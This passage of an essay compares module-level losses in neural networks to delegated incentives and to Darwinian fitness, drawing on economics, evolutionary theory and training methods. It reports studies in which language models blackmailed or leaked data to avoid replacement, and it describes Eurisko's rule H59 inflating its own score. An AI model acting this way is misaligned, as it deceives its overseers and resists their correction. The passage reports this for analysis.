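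Updates to later modules can also hide the damage. With the second multiplier at −0.5, its own gradient is −10, so a step size of 0.1 moves it to 0.5. If both modules update together, L falls from 12.5 to about 4.2, and an engineer watching only the network's total loss would not see that the first module's update would have raised it on its own.

An employer usually has to accept some distortion because no contract can depend on the agent's full contribution. An engineer can avoid it by training the module on L, which makes g equal to f in the notation of the employment model. Backpropagation computes each parameter's marginal effect on the final error, which is far more than an employer can learn from a company's profits. Engineers who use a separate loss anyway often do so to save memory or communication.

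That saving makes the distortion harder to see, because measuring θ requires ∇L, and computing ∇L requires the backward pass that a separate loss is supposed to avoid. An engineer could occasionally check a few examples, much as an employer might audit some of the work. Gibbons and Kaplan consider a principal who pays a fixed amount to replace a measure with one at a smaller angle to the true goal. Yin and colleagues' method of giving every auxiliary network a copy of the final readout seems similar, since it adds some communication between modules in the hope of making their losses better guides to that goal.

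θ measures the specification gap only for small changes at one moment in training. Two gradients that point the same way now can diverge later, and neither shows what objective the module has learned.

### Delegation within one mind or one program

Economists and computer scientists have already applied the idea of delegation to parts of a single system. In *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, Rayo and Becker (2007) treat happiness as a tool for ranking possible actions and compare its design to that of an incentive. Their 2005 draft makes evolution a metaphorical principal and the individual its agent. The agent is a hunter-gatherer looking for fruit, who can see where the fruit and the dangers are. Inborn instructions for every movement would waste that knowledge, so the happiness function rewards the size of the harvest and lets the individual choose the route.

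The body can produce only a limited range of happiness, and the individual cannot tell apart actions with nearly the same expected happiness. Under those limits, the best happiness function jumps from its lowest to its highest value at a single harvest size. When the individual can detect very small differences, the jump comes at the harvest expected from the best available action. As opportunities improve, the jump should move to a larger harvest, which would explain why people get used to success.

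In this model, happiness depends on the harvest that selection favours, so it isn't a distorted measure in Baker's sense. Problems arise when the surroundings change faster than the happiness function can adapt. Rayo and Becker expect this to have left people maladapted to the modern world in many respects.

Their model also uses both fitness and delegation, at different levels. Individuals whose happiness functions lead to larger harvests have more descendants, so selection acts on the functions. Within a lifetime, the individual responds to happiness. If a module corresponds to the individual, its loss corresponds to happiness, not to fitness. Selection would then have to correspond to something else, such as engineers keeping the kinds of loss that have produced good networks and abandoning the others.

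*The Brain as a Hierarchical Organization* (Brocas and Carrillo, 2008) models principal and agent as two systems in one brain that differ in what they know, how far ahead they look and how strongly a reward attracts them. The less informed system cannot dictate the right choice in every situation, so it relies on simple rules. When the systems differ in information and time horizon, it requires consumption and labour to rise together. When they differ in information and in the pull of rewards, its best rule is a cap on consumption. These rules resemble the restrictions that employers impose when they cannot design a better incentive.

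The closest precedent in machine learning is the maze-navigation system in *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1992). It has several levels of managers, each of which sets tasks for the sub-managers below it. A sub-manager needs no initial knowledge of what a command means, because it learns which actions earn reward while that command is in force. As the system learned, it explored the maze more efficiently than non-hierarchical Q-learning, a standard method.

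*Feudal Reinforcement Learning* requires managers to reward sub-managers for obeying, whether or not this serves the level above, and calls this rule reward hiding. Suppose a manager needs to reach the east side of a maze but orders its sub-manager to go north. The sub-manager earns its reward by going north, even if that leads to a dead end. Dayan and Hinton therefore built in a proxy objective deliberately. It makes the sub-manager's job easier to learn, because the reward depends only on whether it obeyed, not on whether the command was wise.

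The system can also correct bad proxies. The manager answers to its own superior, so if going north keeps failing to satisfy that superior, the manager can learn to give a different order. Vezhnevets and colleagues' later system works similarly. Researchers have since extended the idea to several agents acting at once, where only the top manager receives the reward for the overall task and has to solve a principal–agent problem with the others. Most gradient-isolated networks have no such way to correct a proxy. The engineer chooses each module's loss before training, and nothing in the system changes it if it serves the network badly.

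### Separate models and modules of one network

The principal–agent model fits more naturally when each part is a complete AI model. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) considers systems in which a supervising language model splits a task among other language models and combines their answers. It argues that economists' tools apply when those other models have information that the supervisor lacks and when their goals conflict with the supervisor's.

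The information condition is easy to meet. Each sub-agent has its own instructions, perhaps its own tools, and its own context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. The supervisor usually sees the answer but not all the steps behind it. Reading everything would undo much of the benefit of delegating, and it might not all fit in the supervisor's context window. Rauba and colleagues doubt that better access would remove the problem, because nobody can yet reliably infer a model's intentions from its internal computations.

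Rauba and colleagues draw their evidence of conflicting goals from tests of scheming, in which models covertly pursue aims that their users don't share. In one set of simulations, models from several developers resorted to blackmail or leaked sensitive information when that was the only way to avoid replacement or reach their goals. The researchers match such behaviour to two standard problems in economics. Moral hazard occurs when a model secretly works against its principal during a task. Adverse selection occurs when a model hides its aims until people trust it with more power, much as a seller might hide a used car's faults until it is sold.

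The evidence for scheming mostly concerns models working for people. Rauba and colleagues present scheming between language models as a future possibility and report no experiment of their own. They do describe what a fully developed principal–agent problem among AI systems would involve, and a module with a separate loss has only some of those features.

A module can meet the condition about goals in a weak sense, because its loss may reward changes that harm the network. The information condition fits less well. A module's parameters may be as hard to interpret as a whole model's, but an engineer can tell whether a small update helps without interpreting them, to a good approximation, by checking the angle between the gradients of the module's loss and the network's loss. A supervising model has no comparable way to calculate whether a sub-agent's report leaves out something important.

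Sub-agents and modules also communicate differently. A sub-agent can tailor its message to the reader. When Holmström was a young corporate planner collecting data for a company's investment model, factory staff wanted to know which numbers would win their plants enough money. A module also passes on numbers, but a stop-gradient prevents it from learning how later modules use them, so it can learn to influence those modules only if doing so also lowers its own loss. Later modules train directly on its output and can learn to compensate for its faults, whereas a supervisor that works from instructions alone gets no such training on its sub-agents' habits.

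A language model receives its task when someone uses it, and may bring aims that it acquired in earlier training. The principal can still change the instructions, check the work or give the task to another model. A module's separate loss, by contrast, operates only during training, but any distortion it introduces remains in the module's parameters until an engineer retrains it.

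## Whether a module with its own loss meets the conditions for selection

A module's separate loss is its fitness only if training the module is a kind of selection. The simplest case to check is a module whose parameters gradient descent overwrites at each step.

Lewontin's conditions for selection are variation, inheritance, and differences in survival and reproduction. Of these, the module best satisfies inheritance. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies the conditions to populations of AI agents and replaces inheritance with retention, which requires only that each version resemble the one before it, so copying is unnecessary. With a small learning rate, a module changes very little in one step, so it easily meets this requirement.

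It is less clear that the module meets the condition of variation. At any moment it has one set of parameters, so there is no second version to select. The network's other modules differ from it, but a first block and a fourth block do different jobs, so they aren't competing versions of one thing the way light and dark moths are. The module does vary over time, and the best defence of the fitness reading relies on this variation.

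Modules don't meet the remaining condition, which Hendrycks states as different variants having different propagation rates. AI agents could meet it because companies copy the successful ones. But a module with a loss of 0.1 and a module with a loss of 10 each remain one module at the next training step, so they are equally fit in the biological sense.

### Two ways for an average to rise

The Price equation, the identity from which Frank derives a general law of learning, makes the difference exact. For a population whose members have some measurable trait z, it reads:

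Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

The left side is the change in the average of z. On the right, w is the number of successors a member leaves, counting the member itself if it survives, and w̄ is the average of w. The covariance Cov(w, z) is positive when members with a high z tend to leave more successors. Δz is the difference between a member's z and the average z of its successors, and E(wΔz) averages this difference over the population, giving more weight to members with more successors. Frank explains that the first term is the change due to shifting frequencies, with every trait value held fixed, and the second is the change in the values themselves. Selection therefore belongs in the first term, while mutation and learning belong in the second.

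Let z be a module's score on some test. Suppose training adjusts three modules in place and raises their scores by 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2. Each module is its own only successor, so every w is 1. Since w doesn't vary, its covariance with z is zero, and so is the first term. The second term is (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.2)/3 = 0.4, which is the whole improvement in the mean score.

Now suppose three modules score 1, 2 and 3, and an engineer deletes the first and copies the third without changing any parameters. The modules leave 0, 1 and 2 successors, so w̄ is again 1. The average of w times z is (0×1 + 1×2 + 2×3)/3 = 2.67. Subtracting the product of the two averages, 1 × 2, gives a covariance of 0.67. The second term is zero because no module's score changed, so the average score rises by the covariance alone, from 2 to 2.67.

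The equation is true of any change, so a positive covariance doesn't prove that selection took place. The engineer could have got the same figures by choosing modules at random. But when every w is 1, no trait can have spread by giving its bearers more successors, so the first case isn't selection. The separate loss still affects the second term, because it determines how far and in which direction each module moves, just as a teacher affects what pupils know without affecting how many children they will have. Frank compares a related method, in which one network's learned parameters overwrite another's, to Lamarckian inheritance, where offspring receive what their parents acquired.

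There is no selection inside the module either. Frank shows that the second term can be expanded if the members of the population are groups, because the change within each group is the sum of a covariance among its own members and a change within those members. If modules are the groups and their units (the artificial neurons) are the members, any selection among units would appear in the covariance part of the 0.4. That covariance is also zero, because gradient descent adjusts units in place, and a layer with 500 units before a training step has the same 500 afterwards. The same holds for individual weights, and the change within a weight can't be expanded further.

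Frank assigns gradient descent to the part of the general law that comes from the covariance term, with the learning rate replacing the covariance matrix of a population's traits. The substitution is legitimate in a law meant to classify algorithms, but the term then no longer measures selection, because an engineer picks the learning rate and it doesn't measure how much modules differ. A single module is a population of one and has no variance, so its covariance matrix is zero, and under the original term the module would never change.

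### Choosing a different population

The result depends on counting modules, and a defender can propose counting something else. Commenters on Douglas's forum post *Optimisation* (2026) had an exchange of this kind. The post distinguishes behaviour guided by predictions from behaviour that some process has selected for its results, and it lists gradient descent on Atari games as selective. One commenter objected that gradient descent has no pool of candidates, accepts and rejects nothing, and involves no real competition, and added that language models trained with evolution strategies, which do test random variants, reportedly behave differently from those trained by gradient descent. Another replied that gradient descent could be seen as choosing among all possible small steps from the current position according to the local slope of the loss.

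The losing steps that this reply relies on never exist. Backpropagation computes the slope for every parameter in one backward pass, without trying any alternative, whereas Whitelam and colleagues' procedure tests a real mutant. Possible steps also lack inheritance, because the same directions are available at every point, whether or not they "lost" at the previous step. Even if steps did compete, the units of selection would be the steps, not the module they change.

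Douglas's distinction doesn't require a module to meet the conditions for selection. Douglas uses it mainly to warn that a system can reliably produce an outcome without intending it, and that such a system may behave badly in unfamiliar conditions. Gradient descent can produce such systems whether or not it closely resembles natural selection. The fitness reading makes a stronger claim, since it assigns fitness to a particular part of the network.

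Another candidate population consists of all the possible settings of the module's parameters, each with a share of the total. Before a training step, the current setting has a share of 1 and every other setting has a share of 0. In the Price equation, selection multiplies each share by that setting's relative fitness. A share of 0 therefore stays 0, so selection alone could never bring in the next setting. Grimmer's derivation avoids this only by assuming a hypothetical population that is already spread out. Counting settings also makes them the units of selection, instead of the module. They resemble alleles that compete for one place on a chromosome, and the module resembles the place. One setting replacing another would not show that selection favoured the module, just as one allele replacing another does not show that selection favoured the place.

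Another suggestion in the forum exchange involves a population that actually exists, the small circuits in a network's random initial weights. Some of these circuits may by chance already do something useful, and gradient descent might work largely by favouring and fine-tuning them. The commenter thought this would explain why most weights end up at zero. A reply called the comment false without saying which part.

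Erden (2025) develops a similar view at more length in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*. A network with far more parameters than it needs starts with a great variety of random weight patterns, and gradient descent amplifies the useful ones and diminishes the rest. But Erden adds that this cycle doesn't repeat, because the variety runs out as training settles, and the network can't generate more in one place without disturbing what it has learned elsewhere. Erden connects this with the tendency of networks to lose old skills when they learn new ones.

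The competitors in this account are patterns of weights inside a module, so selection among them would not be selection of modules, just as competition among the mitochondria in one plant is not selection of plants. A process that uses up its initial variation without producing more is also limited in what it can build. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, illustrates this limit with a progressive sieve, a cylinder divided by meshes that get finer towards the bottom. When beads of many sizes are poured in, only the smallest reach the bottom. The sieve doesn't change any bead, so none can be smaller than the smallest one that went in, even though the result looks like the work of repeated selection. Weathering similarly dissolves the softer minerals in granite and leaves quartz sand on a beach.

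Gradient descent does more than filter what is already in the initial network. It changes the weights during training and can produce combinations that were not there at the start. In the terms of the Price equation, however, this extra power comes from changing the weights in place rather than from selection.

### Lasting without reproducing

The best defense of treating a module's loss as Darwinian fitness drops the requirement that the module reproduce. It comes from a dispute about the Gaia hypothesis, the idea that life and its environment together keep the Earth habitable. Richard Dawkins and Stephen Jay Gould objected that natural selection could not have produced such a system, because there is only one Earth and it has no offspring. A module trained in place is also a single system without offspring.

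W. Ford Doolittle answered that selection can work through survival, without reproduction. If some things last longer than others because of their traits, those traits will become more common among whatever remains. In *Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?*, Arthur and Wilkinson (2026) call this "selection by survival" and credit it to Bouchard and Charbonneau. One of Bouchard's examples is Pando, a grove of quaking aspen whose trunks all grow from one root system. Pando has lasted thousands of years by sending up new trunks, without needing a population of other groves to compete with.

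In its simplest form, selection by survival is another sieve, since it removes things from a fixed set and adds none. Even this requires some things to outlast others, so a network whose modules all survive training doesn't qualify.

The philosopher Justin Garson has worked out a version for the brain, which is closer to a neural network than a planet is. Neurons don't have offspring, but some neurons and synapses last longer than others, so Garson (2012), in *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain*, takes a synapse's fitness to be its propensity to persist. In the usual account of neural selection, the brain grows more synapses than it will keep, largely at random, and their activity then determines which ones survive. This cycle recurs in different regions at different stages of life, so the process gets new variation, unlike a sieve.

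Garson contrasts this with neural construction, in which activity strengthens a synapse or causes a new one to form, and no other synapse has to weaken or disappear. For a synapse to be selected, its effects must cause it to be reinforced over another synapse, not just reinforced. Without that restriction, almost everything in the brain would count as selection, because a synapse that is often active usually becomes more likely to be active again.

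By this test, gradient descent on a module's own loss looks like construction, because the loss explains why a weight grew, but the weight didn't have to displace another one. Features inside a module are rivals to some extent, because once one has removed an error, the gradient no longer pushes the others to remove it. Modules under a shared loss can be rivals in the same way, since they all respond to a single error. Separate losses reduce this rivalry by giving each module its own error. This counts against the fitness reading, under which separate losses should make modules more like competing organisms.

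Garson requires a population whose members affect one another's chances of persisting or reproducing, because he wants to exclude cases like rocks on a beach. Soft rocks erode sooner than hard ones, so the rocks persist differentially. Yet no biologist would say that a rock's hardness has the function of resisting the waves, or that a rock that crumbles has malfunctioned. Scattered rocks fail Garson's requirement because they don't affect one another's chances. But the requirement also excludes Lewontin's two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use, which most biologists would call a case of selection.

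The requirement that members of a population affect one another also proved too weak. Garson (2024), in *Functions and Populations*, reviews the counterexamples. In a pile of rocks by the shore, the waves make the hard rocks grind down the soft ones, so the rocks affect one another. Garson had replied that each rock touches only its neighbours, whereas members of a population interact with many others. Critics then pointed to rocks that smash together as they roll down a mountain, or that spend a long time in a rock tumbler. Garson accepts that requiring dense interaction doesn't exclude these cases, and that the theory needs revision.

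One of the critics, Brandon Conley, would keep the requirement of reproduction and explain the functions of synapses differently. He argues that a synapse can derive its function from the mechanism that produced it, if that mechanism evolved to produce useful synapses. If the same were true of networks, a module would owe its function to the engineers who chose its loss, whether or not it had outlasted other modules. This view is much closer to the delegation reading than to the fitness reading.

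### Selection in a single changing thing

Garson's account still requires several things that can persist or disappear. Arthur removes that requirement as well. In place of Lewontin's conditions, Arthur offers a recipe for what he calls cumulative selection, which can apply to a single system as it changes:

1. The system's features vary randomly over time.
2. Some states of the system last longer than others.
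3. The persistence of the current state is similar to that of recent states.

A state's persistence is the time it takes to change by some set amount. The system soon changes again after becoming less persistent but tends to stay as it is after becoming more persistent, so it spends most of its time in persistent states. The last condition keeps the system from losing its progress at every step.

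To show that this can build something unlikely, Arthur adapts an example from Dawkins. A lock has 23 wheels, each showing one of 26 letters, and opens on a particular phrase. Someone who spins all the wheels once a second would need about 10²⁵ years on average to hit the phrase. If each wheel stays put once it shows the right letter, the expected time falls to about ten minutes, even if the letters must come right in order. The speedup doesn't require reproduction, since there is only one lock throughout.

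Lewontin's process is a special case of the recipe, with a whole population as the system. Suppose a variant makes up a share p of the population and has a small fitness advantage s. Its share grows by about s·p(1 − p) per generation, so the time it takes to grow by a small amount ε is roughly:

ε / (s·p(1 − p))

With p at one half and ε at 0.01, the population's present state lasts four generations if the fitter variant has a 1% advantage, and two if it has a 2% advantage. Fitness therefore affects persistence, as Arthur points out, but here greater fitness shortens how long the present state lasts, because fitness is a property of the population's members and persistence is a property of the state of the whole population. Something can undergo cumulative selection without having a fitness in the ordinary sense.

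Arthur applies the recipe to gradient descent, with the whole neural network as the system and its parameters as the features. Training on random batches of examples makes the parameters vary. States near the optimum have smaller gradients than states far from it, so they change more slowly. The learning rate is small, so each state resembles the last. Arthur says the example is mainly meant to stimulate ideas. He raises the objection that the variation isn't random because the gradient directs it, but replies that selective breeding also directs variation yet satisfies Lewontin's conditions.

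The comparison with breeding doesn't fully answer the objection. A breeder chooses which animals reproduce, so some still have more offspring than others. In gradient descent, the loss falls almost entirely because of the direction of each step, and very little because some states persist longer than others. The loss can fall even when all states persist equally. Suppose the loss is L = x²/2, x starts at 4, and each step moves x downhill by 0.5, however steep the slope. Every state on the way lasts exactly one step, but x still reaches the minimum in eight steps and the loss falls from 8 to 0.

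The opposite experiment keeps the differences in persistence but makes the direction of each step random. A parameter that took large steps where the loss is steep and small ones where it is gentle would stay longest where the loss is flat. Some flat regions are minima, but others are plateaus where the network performs badly. Persistence depends on the steepness of the loss, not its height. With a learning rate of 0.01, a state with a loss of 5 and a gradient of 0.001 moves by 0.00001 in one step. A state in a narrow valley may have a loss of only 0.01 but a gradient of 1, so it moves a thousand times as far.

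### One module as the system

Arthur lets the investigator choose the system, so the investigator can choose a single module. The module's features are then its parameters, and the recipe fits the module about as well as it fits the network. If the module has a separate loss and a stop-gradient, how long it stays unchanged depends on the gradient of that loss. It can therefore settle in a state that harms the network, as the first multiplier in the toy network did at 4.

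The strongest support the recipe offers for the fitness reading is that a separate loss gives a module its own conditions for staying the same. Changes in earlier modules may still make it change again, but later modules cannot.

Meeting the recipe's three conditions does not show that the module is a natural unit, because half of a layer, a single weight, or every third parameter in the network also meets them. The module differs from these arbitrary collections in that an engineer has drawn a boundary around it and supplied a loss for everything inside. The delegation reading describes that fact directly, without appealing to persistence.

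A dead unit is a clearer test case. Many networks use units that add up their weighted inputs, add a constant called the bias, and output the result if it is positive and zero if it is not. Suppose one has a single input that always lies between 0 and 1, a weight of 1 and a bias of −3. The sum is never above −2, so the output is always zero. A slight change to the weight or the bias would leave it at zero, so the gradient for both is zero. The unit contributes nothing to the network, and gradient descent will never alter it unless something else changes the range of its input.

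Arthur defines an adaptation as a feature value, or a set of them, that makes a state more persistent. By that definition, the bias of −3 is about as good an adaptation as a unit could have. Yet the loss never favoured it. The unit may have died when one oversized step pushed its bias too low, and the network might do better with the unit working. Garson's theory gives a more sensible answer because it ties a function to an activity that helped a thing persist, and a dead unit persists without any activity.

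The dead unit takes up space in the network without helping, as a parasite might, but it gains nothing by this. It doesn't spread to other units or take anything from them, and its share of the network stays the same. A meiotic driver, by contrast, gains by getting into more offspring than its rivals.

The same thing can happen to a whole module. Suppose every unit in a gradient-isolated layer is dead, and no connection carries the input around it. The layer then outputs zeros for every example, so its auxiliary network can only make the same guess every time. The module's separate loss stays high, but none of that error produces a gradient for the layer's parameters. Similarly, an expert in a mixture-of-experts model gets no gradient from the model's prediction error if it receives no tokens. Some training methods also shrink all parameters slightly at each step, which would slowly change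 both the layer and the expert. Without that shrinkage, both would persist unchanged, even though the layer would have one of the worst losses available to it. So if fitness means persistence, a module's loss does not measure its fitness.

A defender could require that a state persist because its loss is low. This excludes dead units and dead layers, and it fits a module that has settled at a good minimum. But the loss then becomes a separate standard for sorting persistent states into successes and failures, and persistence no longer defines what it means for the module to do well.

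## Training methods in which modules are copied and deleted

Some training methods copy some modules and delete others. The older ones come mostly from evolutionary computation, in which a program keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores them and breeds new candidates from the best. A candidate is usually a complete solution, such as all the weights of a network, so its parts are kept or deleted together. But a program can also breed the parts separately.

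### Neurons that change partners

SANE, short for Symbiotic, Adaptive Neuro-Evolution, breeds individual neurons. Each neuron in its population is a list of weighted connections to a network's inputs and outputs. The Chessprogramming wiki's page *David E. Moriarty* outlines one generation. The program first clears every neuron's fitness. Then, many times over, it joins randomly chosen neurons into a network and tests it on the task. Each neuron receives the score of every network it joins, and its fitness is the average of those scores. The program then crosses the fittest neurons, giving each new neuron some connections from each parent, and adds a few random changes.

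Neurons vary in their connections, offspring inherit those connections, and a neuron's average score across the networks it joins determines whether it breeds. Each score measures a complete network, but neurons still differ in fitness because they work in different networks. If one neuron's networks score 40, 50 and 60 and another's score 20, 30 and 40, their averages are 50 and 30. If the same neurons always worked together, they would all have the same average, and selection could not favour one over another. Randomly regrouping the neurons prevents this, much as recombination separates alleles that would otherwise be inherited together.

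*Efficient Reinforcement Learning Through Symbiotic Evolution* (Moriarty and Miikkulainen, 1996) tested SANE on the inverted pendulum, a pole balanced on a moving cart. SANE formed effective networks 9 to 16 times faster than the Adaptive Heuristic Critic, an early method with a separate value learner, and twice as fast as Q-learning and GENITOR, which evolves whole networks. One reason is that SANE's population of neurons stays varied. A network needs neurons that do different jobs, so if one type becomes too common, the networks it joins do worse and its fitness drops.

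Cooperative coevolution evolves each part of a solution in a separate species, whose members breed only with each other. To score an individual, the program combines it with members of the other species and measures how well the complete solution works. Potter and De Jong, in *Cooperative Coevolution*, used a simple string-matching task to show that selecting for improvement in the whole collection can be enough to produce useful parts that nobody designed. Their program also removes a species that contributes too little and adds a new one when progress stalls.

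The method has a known weakness, which R. Paul Wiegand named relative overgeneralization. *Cooperative Coevolution and Univariate Estimation of Distribution Algorithms* explains it with two infinitely large species. A part's fitness is its average score over all possible partners:

fitness of type i = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ yⱼ

Here aᵢⱼ is the score of a team made of type i and type j, and yⱼ is the share of type j in the other species. The share of type i then grows or shrinks in proportion to its fitness.

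Suppose one species has types A, B and C, and the other has X, Y and Z. All types are equally common within their species. A with X scores 10, B or C with Y or Z scores 6, and every other pair scores 0. A's fitness is 10/3, or about 3.3, while B and C each have a fitness of 12/3 = 4. After one generation, A's share of its species falls from 33% to 29%, and so does X's. A now meets X less often, so its fitness drops to 2.9, while that of B and C rises to 4.2. The highest-scoring pair, A with X, eventually disappears, and types that score moderately well with several partners replace it.

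None of these modules biases its own copying, as a meiotic driver does, and only whole teams are scored. Selection among modules can therefore make the whole worse even when no module has its own objective.

The obvious fix is to score each part with its best partner. A then gets 10, B and C get 6, and A spreads. Liviu Panait proved that an idealised version of this method converges to the best team if there is a single best team. Trying every partner takes too much computation in practice, but using the best of N random partners also works with high probability if N is large enough. In *A Sensitivity Analysis of a Cooperative Coevolutionary Algorithm Biased for Optimization*, Panait, Wiegand and Luke examined a compromise that shifts each part's score towards its score with ideal partners by an amount set in advance. They found that its success was quite sensitive to the problem.

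Colby and Tumer combine a stored set of good partners with the difference evaluation, which is the team's score minus what the team would score if a given part were removed or replaced with a default. If a team scores 10 with a part and 7 without it, the part's score is 3. Each part therefore has its own score, which measures its contribution to the team.

### A heuristic that took the credit

Eurisko scored its heuristics, or rules of thumb, on their own records. Lenat's *EURISKO* describes how the program looked for new ideas in fields such as chip design and naval war games, where its fleets won national tournaments in 1981 and 1982. Some heuristics operated on other heuristics. Each heuristic had a Worth between 0 and 1000, and, all else being equal, the program gave priority to those with a higher Worth.

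In Eurisko, variation, inheritance and deletion based on results all took place among parts of one program. One of its rules was to generalise anything that had worked many times, so Eurisko made a variant of a heuristic called H12 by replacing an AND in its conditions with an OR. The variant inherited everything else. It passed the first check for relevance much more often than H12 but was truly relevant no more often, so Eurisko deleted it. The program then wrote several new heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake, and followed each only some of the time while recording the results. The first and a variant of the second became permanent.

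H59, one of the first rules that Eurisko wrote for itself, listed itself as a discoverer of every new conjecture of high worth, and its own Worth rose to 999. Lenat found this kind of trick hard to prevent because the rules had full access to the program's code and could have changed any safeguard. He finally put a small amount of code where no rule could modify it.

H59 fits the fitness reading because it gained without helping the program, and because the cure was a form of policing. It fits the delegation reading equally well, since Lenat wanted useful heuristics and Worth rewarded heuristics that were listed as useful. A high Worth is not the same as having descendants, though it could lead to them, because the program ran high-Worth rules more often and made variants of rules that had succeeded many times. H59's trick in itself raised only a score. Another heuristic affected survival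 directly. It was a rule that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be eliminated, and because it was machine-made itself, it was among the first that Eurisko eliminated.

A more direct link between a part's own error and its number of copies appears in a model of the brain. Vladar and Szathmáry (2018), in *Coupled Hebbian learning and evolutionary dynamics in a formal model*, imagine many groups of neurons that all try to solve the same problem. A group whose answer misses the target by Δ has this fitness:

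W = exp(−βΔ²)

With β = 1, a group that misses by 0.5 has a fitness of 0.78, and one that misses by 2 has a fitness of 0.02. The better groups copy their connections, with small changes, over those of the worse groups until a good solution has spread to every group. Vladar and Szathmáry argue that older theories of neural selection were incomplete because they lacked this kind of heredity. They assume that groups of neurons can copy one another, but they do not specify the mechanism.

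In this model, a group's own error determines its fitness. But each group produces a complete answer, so the groups compete to do the same job, unlike the blocks of a gradient-isolated network.

### Pathways and replaced units

PathNet, which Chrisantha Fernando and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2017, combines evolution with gradient descent. Each layer of the network contains many small modules, and a pathway is a list of a few modules to use in each layer. The program picks two pathways from a population and trains each for a while, changing only the modules on that pathway. It then overwrites the worse pathway with a slightly mutated copy of the better one.

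Pathways thus vary, and whether one is copied and survives depends on how its whole set of modules performs. A copied pathway is only a list of modules and contains no weights, so two pathways that include the same module share its parameters. A module on many pathways therefore gets more training, but it does not become more numerous. Modules can still be lost, because after the first task PathNet freezes those on the best pathway and resets the rest to random weights before starting a second task.

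Continual backpropagation replaces individual units. Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues developed it because networks that learn one task after another can gradually lose the ability to learn. In one of their tests, each task was to tell two kinds of image apart. An ordinary network's accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th. Their 2024 paper in *Nature*, *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, describes a remedy that keeps a running average of each unit's utility:

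utility = size of the unit's output × total size of its outgoing weights

The program periodically resets a unit with low utility, giving it new random incoming weights and setting its outgoing weights to zero so that the reset does not disturb the network's output. A unit with zero outgoing weights has zero utility, so the program protects a new unit from replacement for a while. This method would remove the dead unit with a bias of −3, because a unit that outputs nothing has no utility.

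Useful units last longer, but they are not copied. A failed unit's replacement is drawn from the same random distribution whatever the surviving units are like. Unlike a process that only removes units, this one keeps receiving new variation, but it can't build on earlier successes by making modified copies of them. Utility also differs from the loss. A unit with a large output and large outgoing weights has a high utility even if its effect on the network's answer is harmful, and only gradient descent can then correct that effect.

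### Copying experts

Engineers can turn an ordinary language model into a mixture of experts by copying parts of it, a practice called upcycling. *Upcycling Language Models for Multiple Specialized Domains* (2026) copies a feed-forward layer once for each subject area. All the copies initially give the same output, and the weights that combine them add up to one, so the enlarged model starts out behaving exactly like the original. Training on one subject then changes only that subject's experts and the routers, which choose experts for each token. Each expert therefore learns from a loss measured on its own kind of text, which comes close to a separate loss. But every subject gets one copy and no copy is deleted, so no selection takes place.

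*Marco-MoE* (2026) explains that identical copies struggle to specialise because training has no initial differences between them to build on. *SPRI* (2026) reviews ways to add variation, such as adding noise or resetting some of the weights, and warns that unstructured changes can damage what the model has already learned. Its own method splits the original weights mathematically and gives different experts different pieces.

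Engineers sometimes use evolutionary terms for methods that don't involve natural selection. *EvoMoE* (2025) uses "expert evolution" for a formula that computes every new expert by combining the first expert's weights and latest gradient in randomly varying proportions. It trains only the first expert. The others inherit from it and differ from one another, but they don't compete. *Upcycling Instruction Tuning from Dense to Mixture-of-Experts via Parameter Merging* starts with versions of one model saved at different points in its training, and uses a genetic algorithm and merging to make more experts. The stated purpose is to make the new experts sufficiently diverse.

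Engineers enlarging an existing mixture of experts can also give more copies to the experts with the highest importance scores, which they calculate from gradients. This has worked better than copying all the experts equally. For one generation at least, this method meets Lewontin's conditions: experts differ, copies inherit the weights of the originals, and some experts leave more copies than others because of what they do. The number of successors now varies, so the first term of the Price equation no longer has to be zero. Meanwhile, the model trains on a shared loss.

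Copying modules does not always create a new generation. *Function Over Form* (2026) duplicates the busiest experts on less busy processors and sends each token to the duplicate with the least work. The program recomputes the arrangement after each large batch. These duplicates provide extra places to run an expert but create no new variants.

*How Many Experts Are Enough?* (2025) tests whether a new expert deserves to stay. After adding a further expert, the program switches off the one it added before and compares the two losses:

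ΔL = loss without the expert − loss with the expert

If ΔL is positive, the expert stays. If it is zero or negative, the program removes the expert, and after enough failures it stops adding any. This happens only in the first tenth of training. The test resembles Colby and Tumer's difference evaluation, and it ties an expert's survival to the whole model's loss. But if two experts do the same useful job equally well, switching off either one may not raise the loss, so each looks useless while the other is present. A new copy is in this position until it has learned something different.

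Copies may also compete for tokens, because the router sends each token to only a few experts. *Reversible Foundations* (Shravan, 2026) describes a model with 460 experts, grown in stages from the trained weights of smaller models. Suppose an engineer enlarges a model by making several identical clones of each expert, and the router consistently sends tokens to one clone in each family and none to the rest. Selection has no differences in ability to act on at first, because the clones are identical. An initial advantage unrelated to a clone's own weights can determine which one receives tokens, and training then improves that clone. Biologists would call the initial outcome drift, a change in the make-up of a population that comes from chance. The unused clones also remain in the network, with their weights unchanged, unless an engineer removes them.

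### Deleting experts

Engineers delete experts mainly to save memory. In the usual one-shot method, they run sample text through a trained model, score the experts in each layer and remove those with the lowest scores, without further training. *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models* (2026) compares several ways of scoring. One counts how often the router uses each expert. Another adds up the sizes of an expert's outputs, and a third averages those sizes over the tokens that the expert handles.

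The choice of score can decide which expert survives. Suppose one expert handles 100 tokens with an average output size of 5, and another handles 1,000 tokens with an average output size of 1. The first scores lower on frequency and on total output (500 against 1,000), but higher on average output. In *REAP the Experts*, Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025) use an average that also accounts for the weight the router gives each expert. They used this score to remove half of the experts from two large models, and the models still wrote code almost as well as before.

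The sample text matters too, as the environment does for an organism's fitness. *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) compared the 64 experts used most in each layer on encyclopedia articles with the 64 used most on computer code. Only 16% were in both sets, less than the 25% expected by chance. An engineer who scored experts on encyclopedia articles alone could therefore delete many of the ones that matter for code. The paper also reports that almost every expert was used to some extent. The most-used half of the experts in each layer accounted for only 89% of the routing weight on encyclopedia text and 81% on code.

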